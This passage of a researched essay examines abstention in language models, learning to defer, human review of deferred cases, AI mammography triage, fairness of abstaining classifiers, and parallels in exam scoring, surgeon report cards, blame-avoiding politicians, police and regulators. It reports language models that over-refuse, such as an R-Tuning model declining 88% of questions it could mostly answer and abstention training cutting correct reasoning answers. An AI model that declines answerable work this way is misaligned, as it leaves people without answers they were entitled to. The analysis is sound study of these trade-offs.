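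We can use Gao's table to estimate roughly how good a confidence score would have to be to match KARL's result. The model trained with the binary reward got 56.3% right. The score would have to withhold 40.6% of that model's answers, and about two-thirds of the withheld answers would have to be wrong. If it withheld answers at random, 44% of them would be wrong. A good score could plausibly reach two-thirds, although nobody seems to have tried it on this model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy training often weakens a model's own confidence signals, and they had to fit a new probe to the trained model to compensate.

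Chen and colleagues' results show that training can improve abstention without improving the answers. When they told the trained model to guess on every question, it got 20.6% right on PopQA, up from 20.2% before training, and 48.8% on GPQA, up from 48.2%. Its much lower error rate must therefore have come from choosing which questions to decline. That doesn't refute the objection, because Chen and colleagues did not compare their model, at the same coverage, with the original model using a good confidence score to decide when to abstain.

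Zhang, Wang and colleagues also object that abstention training locks a model into one level of coverage. TruthRL's coverage barely moved even when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Coverage did change with some other methods and models. Jha's rewards moved Granite from 0% to 100% abstention, and AWA-RL's courage setting moved coverage in small steps, but each change required another training run.

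### New topics and lost helpfulness

Training by imitation transfers poorly. In R-Tuning, the developer changes the label to "I don't know" for each question the model gets wrong, then trains the model to copy the labels. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on Natural Questions, then tested it on multiple-choice school science questions. The model declined 88% of the questions, although it had answered 82% of them correctly before R-Tuning.

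Reinforcement learning transferred better. On biomedical questions, KARL cut Llama's errors from 44% to 10% and raised the share of right answers from 56% to 58%. The TruthRL rewards cut errors further, to 4%, but right answers fell to 39%. They also reduced Llama's right answers on a set of difficult reasoning problems from 64% to 53%, while KARL reduced them only to 62.5%. Learning caution from trivia can thus make a model abstain on reasoning problems it would have solved. Neither method did much harm to performance on school mathematics.

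In longer replies, a model can leave out a doubtful detail instead of declining the whole request. Chen's training cut the average number of factual claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. A language model that compared replies for quality rated the trained model about as highly as before, and mathematics and coding scores stayed about the same. When the reward was instead the share of claims that the evidence supported, the quality rating fell from 54.7 to 42.2, because the model could score well with true statements that were vague or irrelevant.

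Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever the model's score on a general test fell by more than 10%, so this rule partly ensured that the model stayed useful. The quality ratings also come from another model's preferences, which are only a rough guide to what users need.

The losses may also fall unevenly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that models tend to know less about minority cultures and subjects in less widely used languages. A reward for abstaining that rises as the model's success rate falls would teach it to decline questions on these topics most often, and the people who ask them may have few other sources.

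## What happens to the cases a system declines?

When a system declines a case, the risk of error passes to whoever takes the case next. Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 16 errors. On the other 200 it would be wrong 22% of the time, or 44 times, so answering everything would give 60 errors, a rate of 6%. If reviewers take the 200 cases instead, the overall error rate is

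coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' error rate

Reviewers who get 12% of the declined cases wrong add 24 errors, which brings the total to 40, or 4% of all cases. Overloaded reviewers who get 25% wrong add 50 errors, for a total of 66, or 6.6%, which is worse than if the system had answered every case. The system's selective risk is 2% either way, and a certified error rate would cover only the answered cases.

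Sending reviewers fewer cases can help. Suppose 30 of the 44 errors are among the 100 cases with the lowest confidence. If the system declines only those, and the reviewers can keep their error rate at 12% because the queue is shorter, the total is 16 + 14 + 12 = 42 errors, or 4.2%, which is close to the 4% above with half as many cases to review.

### Learning to defer

Deferral is abstention that sends the case to a named alternative, such as a doctor or another model. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training a system for the accuracy of the whole arrangement, which they called learning to defer. Let s be 1 if the system defers a case and 0 if it answers. Training minimises the sum, over all cases, of

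(1 − s) × loss from the system's answer + s × loss from the next decision-maker's answer

The system should therefore defer when the next decision-maker is likely to do better, not simply when its own confidence is low. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. An ordinary reject option would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

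Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when every error counts equally. The system should defer whenever

probability of its most likely answer ≤ probability that the expert is right on this case

A model that is 60% sure should answer if the doctor who would otherwise take the case has only a 50% chance of being right. If the case would go to a specialist with a 97% chance, a model that is 90% sure should defer, even though 90% is above most confidence cut-offs. But if using the specialist's time counts as 0.1 of an error, the 97% drops to 87%, and the model should keep the case.

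To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the network's list of classes. The loss on each training case is

−log(probability given to the right class) − e × log(probability given to "defer")

where e is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the most likely class has a 60% chance of being right and the expert 80%. At the minimum of this loss, the network gives the class 0.6/1.8 = 0.33 and "defer" 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, so it defers, as the rule requires.

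Joint training can also let a simple classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with two groups and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. Trained alone, it fits neither group well. If an expert is always right about the larger group, the classifier can leave that group to the expert and fit the smaller one. But their training loss doesn't guarantee this. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), such losses, including later versions for several experts, lack realisable consistency, which means training may miss an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule even when the permitted classifiers allow one.

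### How people judge deferred cases

All of this requires knowing how often the expert is right, and developers usually estimate that from decisions people made without the system. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether such estimates are accurate in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. A model was used to detect animals in the images, and it deferred about 1% of them. It was right on 97.8% of the images it kept but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred.

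In the historical data, individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of images correctly. But when 198 people recruited online judged 80 deferred images without any message from the AI, they were right only 58.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People also did worse on the images the model got wrong. Without seeing the model's prediction, they were right on 66% of the images it had classified correctly and 51% of those it had misclassified. The experiment used equal numbers of each. Based on these figures, people would be right about 60% of the time on the real mix of deferred images, barely better than the model.

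Telling participants only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues think people inferred that the image was hard and concentrated more, but they didn't measure how long participants spent on each image. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy on average. Without a deferral notice, a wrong prediction lowered participants' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and a correct one raised it by 5.1. On the real mix of deferred images, the net loss would be under one point, so the case for hiding the prediction is weaker than the experiment's averages suggest.

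Clinicians reacted less favourably in a study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The study gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong.

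| | No AI | Predictions shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the lack of a prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. The AI still gave predictions for the other diseases, which may have drawn attention to those. In Bondi's experiment, each image had only one question, so no other predictions competed for attention when the AI deferred.

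The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change. Missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool, and from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Training might therefore help, although the experienced group also contained more physicians and the study was too small to compare the two groups formally.

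These results weaken the evidence from simulations such as the Dutch mammogram study, which assumed that radiologists would read a referred exam just as they had read it without the model.

### Breast screening in practice

Trials with real patients avoid that assumption. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and several have tested software that determines how much human reading each exam gets. These systems mostly sort exams by cancer risk rather than by uncertainty, which makes sense when a missed cancer does far more harm than an extra reading.

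The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The software scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). About 90% of exams went to a single reader, so the average was about 1.1 readings per exam instead of 2, which matches the reported 44% fall in workload.

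The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last screening. This is a good test of triage because it includes cancers in the women whose exams got less attention. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be chance, but the results ruled out an increase of more than 18%, which is within the 20% margin set in advance. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

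The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the improvement may have little to do with the triage. The trial shows that triage and marking together were safe with one reader for most exams. Because a radiologist still read every exam, the trial doesn't show whether the software could have cleared those exams alone.

According to the abstract on cancer.fr, the AITIC trial screened 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and applied two strategies to each exam. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, exams that the software rated low-risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

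| Programme | Comparison | Reading of low-risk exams | Change in workload | Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised | One radiologist | −44% | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Capital Region of Denmark | Before and after | One radiologist | −33.5% | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| AITIC | Both strategies on every exam | None | −63.6% | 6.3 | 7.3 |

The Swedish detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, and the Danish ones from the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The AITIC rates follow from the counts in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The two strategies together found 252 cancers, including 24 that only standard reading found and 54 that only the AI strategy found.

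Of the 24 cancers the AI strategy missed, 11 were in exams the software had rated low-risk, so no radiologist would have seen them. Nine of these were in tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds up a three-dimensional image. If the fall in workload reflects the share of unread exams, about 20,000 exams went unread, with roughly one known missed cancer per 1,800 exams. The true number of missed cancers may be higher, because the 252 exclude any that both strategies missed.

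The AI strategy found 30 more cancers overall, but the 11 women would have been worse off under it. It also caused more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the recall rate on ordinary mammograms rose by 1.3 percentage points.

Screening programmes can choose how much work to save. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives no average for workload savings across studies because the savings depend on where each operator sets the cut-off. It reaches a similar conclusion about recalls, which fell by about a fifth in the Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one.

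### Who gets declined

A cut-off that works well on average can still work badly for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested selective classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. As the classifiers declined more cases, average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy in the group where it was lowest rose less or fell. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving the share of cases answered raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Accuracy in the worst group fell when the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces.

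A confidence cut-off can fail when a classifier relies on a clue that usually works. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to detect the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients who don't have a tube yet, and these patients may still need a diagnosis. Because the misleading clue is clear, the classifier is confident in these errors, and the cut-off doesn't remove them.

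Jones and colleagues analyse this using the margin, which equals the confidence score when the answer is right and the negative of that score when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. The table shows three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with the same width but different averages. The confidence cut-off is one standard deviation for every group.

| Average margin | Accuracy when answering everything | Accuracy with the cut-off | Coverage |
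|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

The first group gains 12 points and the second 8, so the gap between them grows. In the third group, most answers are wrong and the confident ones are wrong even more often, so abstaining on the less confident ones lowers accuracy on the rest. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetrical curves of this kind, accuracy rises with a stricter cut-off if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below.

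They reduced the gap before adding a cut-off, by training the classifier to minimise its loss on whichever group it performs worst on. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. However, this training requires a group label for each case, and developers often don't have these labels.

The groups in the table differ in how often they get an answer, as well as in how accurate those answers are. Jones and colleagues left the difference in answer rates for future work. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, where there is little data to support a confident prediction. So a classifier that is overconfident about a minority gives its members wrong answers, while a well-calibrated one declines more of their cases.

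Whether a person is disadvantaged when a system declines their case depends on what happens next. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers loan applications, where a loan officer decides the cases the model declines. Applicants from under-represented groups are more likely to get uncertain predictions, so they wait longer, and their outcomes depend more on which officer they get. If the officer is biased against them, deferral adds to their disadvantage. Madras and colleagues therefore recommend that a model less biased than the officer defer fewer of that group's cases. However, a careful officer might notice what the model missed.

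A developer can also change which cases the system declines. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested this on predictions of income. When the classifier abstained only on uncertain cases, false negative rates differed between demographic groups by as much as 40 percentage points, the gap between white men and black women. Rejecting predictions that seemed likely to be unfair cut the largest gap between groups to 20 points. These rates cover only the people who got a prediction, so the result is good for everyone only if the declined cases then get a fair decision.

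### When nobody takes over

Research on selective prediction usually assumes that someone will handle the declined cases. Luo and colleagues, for example, describe them as flagged for "future human discretion". A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom late at night may have no reviewer, in which case an abstention leaves them without an answer.

In the example at the start of this section, declining the 200 cases would then withhold 156 right answers to prevent 44 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and an unanswered case loses nothing, declining is worthwhile when the penalty for an error is above about 3.5 points. The penalty has to be above 5.8 points if each unanswered case loses 0.5 points, and above 12.6 if each loses 2.

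Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to an ordinary reject option when the next decision-maker's loss is the same on every case. That assumption could fit an expert who is always right and charges a fixed fee. It fits poorly when people get no answer, because some can easily look elsewhere and others can't. An answer with a 60% chance of being right may be worth giving to someone with no other source but not to someone who can phone a pharmacist, and the system usually doesn't know which of them is asking.

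One compromise is to give the doubtful answer with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that abstention discards information, since even an uncertain prediction can improve a marginal decision. Bondi's experiment gives some reason for caution, because participants followed the model's predictions more when they were less sure of their own judgement, and wrong predictions swayed them more than right ones. But those participants also had a photograph to judge. For someone who has nothing else to go on and would lose 2 points without an answer, a 60% answer is the better choice if the error penalty is below 6.5. A system that declines can reduce the harm by saying where else to ask, if the person can get help there.

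## How do exam-takers, professionals and officials respond to penalties for error?

Candidates in an exam that deducts marks for errors face much the same choice as a language model with a stated penalty. Until 2016 the SAT, an American university admissions test, gave 1 point for a right answer, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong one and gave nothing for a blank. With L = 0.25, Chow's threshold is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. This equals the chance of guessing correctly among the five options in each multiple-choice question, so a blind guess had an expected score of zero. Ruling out one option raised the expected score to 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 1/16 of a point, and ruling out three raised it to 3/8.

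The usual exam scoring formula sets the penalty for a wrong answer just high enough that blind guesses gain nothing on average. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, show that under this formula a blank never has a higher expected score than a guess. Many candidates still leave questions blank.

### Skipping questions worth answering

Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, measured how leaving questions blank affects scores. She gave 406 people at a Harvard laboratory 20 history questions from SAT practice tests, with one wrong option removed from each. Of the 102 participants who faced no penalty, all but one answered every question. The other 304 lost a quarter of a point for each error, but with one option removed, even a blind guess gained them 1/16 of a point on average. About half of these 304 were given the questions as a history quiz,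 while the rest first heard a description of the SAT and received SAT-style scores.

Later in the session, Baldiga asked the same 20 questions again and required an answer to each, which showed how participants would have answered the questions they had skipped.

| Version with a penalty | Group | Questions skipped, out of 20 | Points gained when made to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| History quiz | Men | 2.00 | 0.40 |
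| History quiz | Women | 3.68 | 1.07 |
| Presented as an SAT | Men | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| Presented as an SAT | Women | 2.04 | 0.36 |

The participants got 39% of the skipped questions right when they had to answer them, almost twice the 20% needed to make answering worthwhile. Each skipped question had lost them about 0.24 points. The gains probably didn't come from a second look at the questions, because scores did not rise in the groups that faced no penalty.

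Baldiga also paid participants for accurate estimates of their chances of answering correctly. On the questions they had skipped, the average estimate was between 54% and 62%, depending on the group. The participants were overconfident, yet they still skipped questions that, by their own estimates, they should have answered. The language models in the RiskEval experiments made the opposite mistake, answering when their stated confidence was far below the threshold for doing so.

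Among people who got the same number right in the compulsory round, women scored nearly half a point lower than men in the first round. That is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it moved a woman down almost five places in a ranking of about 150 people. Confidence doesn't explain the gap, since men and women with the same results gave similar estimates. Attitudes to risk explain some of it, but less than half, according to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014). Baldiga offered everyone gambles with the same payoffs as the questions, and women turned down more of them. She speculates that women may be more bothered by giving a wrong answer, and men by admitting that they don't know, but she couldn't test this with her data.

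The gambles are also an imperfect guide to exam behaviour. About 65% of men and 80% of women declined a gamble with a 30% chance of winning, yet both groups answered more than half of the questions they thought they had about a 30% chance of getting right. People seem more willing to bet on their own knowledge than on a random number at the same odds.

### Should exams penalise wrong answers?

Examiners deduct marks for wrong answers to stop lucky guesses from distorting the scores. Suppose candidates know the answers to 10 of 20 five-option questions and guess blindly at the rest. On average two guesses will be right, but one or three is quite common, so candidates with the same knowledge will get different scores. If they leave those 10 questions blank, they will all score 10.

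But the penalty helps only if it changes what candidates do. If everyone answers everything, a candidate with R right answers out of 20 scores

R − (20 − R)/4 = 1.25R − 5

which ranks candidates exactly as a plain count of right answers would. If only some of them leave blanks, and they do so on questions they partly know, the penalty puts them behind equally knowledgeable people who guess.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommend counting only right answers, because that rule makes omissions pointless for everyone. When wrong answers are penalised, whether to guess depends on the candidate's aims. Someone who is sure of 10 answers and needs 10 to pass should leave the other questions blank, while someone who needs 12 has to guess. Candidates must also judge their own uncertainty, which people do badly, and badly written questions can make partial knowledge misleading. Budescu and Bar-Hillel find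 that the advice to answer when one can rule out an option is generally sound but can fail for these reasons.

Akyol, Key and Krishna make the strongest case for penalties. They modelled how candidates decide whether to answer in the Turkish university entrance exam. Women and able students were more averse to risk, but this affected their scores only slightly. Penalties made the scores more accurate by reducing guessing, so Akyol and colleagues consider them worthwhile. An experiment at a Spanish university also provides evidence against the view that penalties disadvantage women. More than 500 microeconomics students took a final exam in which only some questions, chosen at random for each student, carried a penalty. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and their lead was larger on the penalised ones. Able students gained most from the penalties, and more of them were women.

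Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, studied a much larger case, Chile's national university entrance exam, which dropped its penalty in 2015 after an audit. They compared men's and women's results before and after the change. The gender gap in skipped questions narrowed, and so did the gap in scores, mainly among the highest-scoring candidates. This is better evidence than a laboratory quiz about what happens when a university place is at stake. But the rule changed for the whole country at once, so other differences between the years could also have affected the results. The Chilean and Spanish results don't necessarily conflict. A penalty can do little harm to women in a course where they know more than the men, and still keep some able women out of the top scores in a national exam.

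In the United States, the College Board dropped the penalty for wrong answers from the Advanced Placement exams in 2011 and from the SAT in 2016. It described the new SAT scoring as simpler and said it would encourage students to give their best answer to every question. This reasoning is close to Budescu and Bar-Hillel's argument and doesn't depend on any difference between men and women.

Some exam-takers leave questions blank even when errors carry no penalty. Baldiga describes a study by Ben-Shakhar and Sinai (1991) of high-school students in Jerusalem, where girls skipped more questions than boys even when there was no penalty and everyone was told to guess. In Uruguay, a public agency ran an admissions exam without penalties, and it reminded a random group of applicants of this rule and encouraged them to attempt every question. The reminder led women to leave fewer blanks and get more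 answers right. So part of the skipping reflects habit or a misunderstanding of the rules, and candidates may need to be told explicitly that guessing can't lower their score.

Rewarding blank answers has a similar effect to penalising wrong ones. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 mathematics tests in which wrong answers scored 0. Blanks scored 0 on half of the questions and 1 point on the other half, where women left more blanks than men. It is less clear whether candidates mind losing a point more than missing out on one. In *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, people were more willing to guess on hypothetical tests when the scoring rule presented the outcomes as losses. However, Krawczyk (2011), as summarised by Baldiga, found in a field experiment that presenting a real microeconomics question as a chance of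 gain or of loss made no difference to how often students answered it.

An examiner can count errors and blanks, but not the right answers that a cautious candidate withheld. Only the candidate loses from a needless blank. Nobody else relies on the answer, so a wrong guess does no harm beyond adding noise to the score. But a patient may act on a medical chatbot's wrong answer, so the case for dropping penalties from exams doesn't carry over to tests of such systems.

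### Surgeons whose death rates are public

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards that gave each hospital's and surgeon's death rate for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, supporters expected patients to find better surgeons and surgeons to improve, while sceptics expected surgeons to turn away the sickest patients.

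Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of dying if a surgeon operates and a 40% chance with drugs alone. The operation is better for the patient, but only a death after surgery goes on the surgeon's published record. A surgeon who cares only about that record may decline to operate, unless the record's risk adjustment fully accounts for how dangerous the case was.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, to test for such behaviour. They took the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards appeared and subtracted the change over the same period in states without them. This would remove any change that happened everywhere, such as better results for heart patients because of better drugs. They also followed heart-attack patients whether or not they had surgery,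 so surgeons could not change who was in the study by turning patients away.

Surgery shifted away from severely ill patients. Hospitals instead gave these patients less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover, according to the University of Bristol's summary of the findings. The match between patients and hospitals improved, but the working-paper version of *Is More Information Better?* (2002) concludes that the report cards led overall to higher use of resources and worse health, particularly for sicker patients, and left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

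The most important evidence is that sicker patients did worse. If surgeons had only stopped performing operations that were too dangerous to be worthwhile, these patients should have done as well as before or better. But surgeons may not have made all of the choices. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that patients were choosing hospitals and surgeons at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate what the surgeons did. Referring doctors may also have changed where they sent difficult cases. The comparison between states captures the combined effect of all these responses, so it is stronger evidence about the policy than about surgeons' motives.

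Other research gives a more favourable picture. Peterson and colleagues (1998) studied older patients in New York and found that fewer were leaving the state for bypass surgery and that heart-attack patients had become more likely to get it. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationally. However, death rates after surgery would fall whether surgeons improved or avoided dangerous cases. Operations could also have increased overall while decreasing among the sickest patients. Healthcare Economist describes work by Chen and Meinecke that found both patient selection and better care under public reporting. Both probably happened, in which case the effect on a given patient depends largely on how ill that patient is.

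### Adjusting for difficult cases

Risk adjustment compares the number of deaths among a surgeon's patients with the number a statistical model predicts for those patients. Suppose one surgeon operates on 100 people, each with a 2% predicted risk of death, and two die. Another operates on 100 people, each with an 8% predicted risk, and six die. The second surgeon had three times as many deaths but did better than the prediction of eight, while the first only matched the prediction of two.

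Risk adjustment removes much, but not all, of the reason to avoid difficult patients. The surgeon may have information that the model lacks, such as how frail the patient looked on the ward. If the model predicts a risk of 8% and the surgeon judges it to be 15%, the surgeon can expect operating to worsen their adjusted record, even though they may be the patient's best chance. A model with more information about each patient narrows that gap, but no model closes it entirely.

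Chance can also discourage surgeons from taking high-risk patients. With 100 patients at 2% risk, the number of deaths varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 1.4. Adding ten patients at 20% risk doubles the expected number to 4 and raises the standard deviation to about 1.9. The prediction rises too, so the surgeon loses nothing on average. But in an unlucky year, deaths would exceed the prediction by more, and a surgeon who fears a bad headline more than they value a good one would still prefer the lower-risk patients.

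New York went further in 2006 by excluding some of the most dangerous cases from its published results for angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a balloon. These were patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. Bangalore and colleagues (2016) found that doctors then treated more of these patients invasively, although the rate stayed lower than in comparison states. The increase suggests that publishing the results had deterred some treatment. But the public results no longer show which hospitals treat these patients badly, and doctors now have a reason to classify borderline patients as being in shock.

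### Politicians and blame

Politicians can lose office over a decision that helps more people than it hurts. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argues that they mainly try to avoid blame for unpopular actions rather than claim credit for popular ones. He attributes this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to be more sensitive to losses than to gains.

Suppose a reform would leave 60% of voters 10 units better off and the other 40% 10 units worse off. Total gains would exceed total losses by 6 to 4. If voters react twice as strongly to a loss as to an equal gain, the losses outweigh the gains politically by 8 to 6, and the politician does better to leave the reform alone. Doubling the weight on losses has much the same effect as raising the error penalty in Chow's rule, except that the "error" here may be a sound policy with identifiable losers.

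Weaver describes several strategies that follow from this incentive. In agenda limitation, politicians keep a damaging choice from coming up for decision, which is close to plain abstention. In "passing the buck", they hand the choice to someone else, as a system does when it defers. They may also find a scapegoat, or abandon an unpopular position and join the winning side. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver (2013) adds that politicians also generate blame for their opponents, because people pay more attention to negative messages. He argues that this tends to produce stalemate, because each side avoids acting for fear of what the other could say about it.

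Voters who lose a benefit know whom to blame, with help from the politician's opponents, while those who would have gained from an abandoned reform may never hear about it. However, a politician's inaction is weak evidence of blame avoidance, because the politician may oppose the reform or lack the votes to pass it. Handing a technical decision to an expert body can also produce a better decision as well as protect the politician. To tell these motives apart, one would need to know what the politician would have done if nobody could blame them, which Weaver's account offers no direct way to measure.

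### Officials who face only complaints

Appointed officials don't face voters, but the people they deal with can complain. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) models an agency that relies on complaints to discover its officials' mistakes. He assumes that governments use bureaucracies where consumers can't be trusted to choose well for themselves. For example, almost everybody would take a benefit or a visa if they could, so an official has to decide who qualifies.

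People complain only about errors that hurt them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that an applicant qualifies for a benefit. An applicant who is wrongly refused will complain, and an investigation will uncover the mistake, but one who gets the benefit by mistake will keep quiet. The official therefore has a 30% chance of a reprimand after refusing and none after granting, so granting is safer for the official even though it is probably the wrong decision.

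The official grants the benefit for the same reason as in avoidance, to escape being charged with an error. This has the same result as declining to investigate a doubtful claim, though it isn't abstention, because the official makes a decision. The applicant is satisfied, and taxpayers, who bear the loss, have no way of knowing about it.

Prendergast shows that an agency in this position may do best to adopt some of the habits people dislike in bureaucracies:

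- It may ignore legitimate complaints, because officials have less reason to give in if a complaint is less likely to get them into trouble.
- It may monitor officials more in situations where monitoring isn't needed.
- It may delay decisions for too long.
- It may bias its investigations against the people who complain.

These conclusions come from a model and depend on officials caring a good deal about complaints. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) gives some examples that fit the model. An immigration officer may admit an unqualified person to avoid an accusation of racism. US tax investigations dropped sharply around 2000, after Congress increased its oversight of the tax authority, and a newspaper attributed the drop to auditors' fear of losing their jobs. A staff shortage could also reduce investigations, so such examples illustrate the model but do not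 test it.

### The Los Angeles police

Prendergast later found a case in which oversight became stricter and then looser. After the Rampart scandal over corruption and violence in the Los Angeles Police Department, the department introduced a complaint system in 1998 that made it respond more to complaints about officers. It revised the process in late 2002, and oversight eased. *Unintended Consequences of Police Reform* (2021), a set of slides on the study, stresses that researchers can rarely measure both the change in oversight and the response to it.

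Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, reports that arrests per reported crime fell by 40% under the stricter system and returned to their original level afterwards. Officers used the phrase "drive and wave" for driving past a problem and waving instead of stopping to deal with it. Arrests for drug offences and prostitution fell by almost 50% before rebounding. These offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so officers can ignore them with less risk of being noticed.

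A general fall in arrests across the region can't explain the result. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which had its own oversight, showed no such pattern, even at stations surrounded by LAPD territory. *Drive and wave* also reports no change in arrests that other agencies made inside the LAPD's area. If there had been fewer criminals to arrest there, those agencies should have made fewer arrests too.

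Changes within the department are harder to rule out. Bernard Parks led it for most of the period of strict oversight. William Bratton, who favoured more active policing, took over in October 2002, just as the complaint process changed. Some of the rebound could reflect Bratton's policies rather than the looser rules. The Becker Friedman Institute, which published the study as a working paper, says police surveys also suggest "drive and wave" behaviour, which provides some separate support for Prendergast's explanation.

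The fall in arrests doesn't show that the public was worse off either, because the reforms followed serious abuses and some of the arrests that officers stopped making may have been unjustified. Suppose a department makes 100 arrests, 10 of them wrongful. If officers avoid 40 of these arrests, including 8 wrongful ones, the reform prevents most of the wrongful arrests but also 32 justified ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrongful arrest is than a missed justified one, and on whether officers avoid the worst arrests first, neither of which the overall arrest rate can show.

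A suspect who is wrongfully arrested knows it and can complain, but a crime victim may not know that an officer drove past the offender, and the complaint system gave victims little say. The Becker Friedman Institute concludes that reforms should let victims as well as suspects oversee the police. This would give officers a reason to worry about the arrests they fail to make, although drug offences and prostitution often have no victim who could take part.

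### Regulators who keep companies quiet

Company complaints can affect regulators in a similar way. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) studies the commissions that set electricity prices in US states. Its model assumes that regulators want to serve the public but also to avoid criticism, partly because their next job depends on their reputation.

If a commission wrongly orders a utility to cut its prices, the company has every reason to publicise the mistake. If the commission leaves prices too high, the company makes more money and says nothing. Suppose a commissioner sees a 60% chance that prices should come down. Ordering a cut carries a 40% chance of a public mistake, while leaving prices alone carries a 60% chance of a mistake that households are unlikely to find out about. The commissioner can therefore protect their reputation by not opening a review. Leaver calls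 such choices "minimal squawk" behaviour.

The model predicts that this temptation is stronger when terms of office are short and the commissioner will soon be looking for another job. The published version of *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) finds that, in data from the state commissions, longer terms go with more price reviews and lower household electricity bills. The rival theory, capture, holds that regulators gradually come to serve the industry they oversee. If capture were the main problem, prices should be higher under longer terms, because companies would have more time to win a commissioner over.

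This is good evidence against a simple version of capture, but weaker evidence for Leaver's own explanation. Commissioners with longer terms also have more time to learn a technical job and finish a lengthy review, which could lower bills even if nobody worried about criticism. States did not assign the terms at random, so states with longer terms may differ in other ways that affect prices. To separate concern for reputation from experience, one could compare commissioners in the same state who have served equally long but have different amounts of time left. If Leaver is right, those closest to needing a new job should open fewer reviews.

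## When do courts decline to decide?

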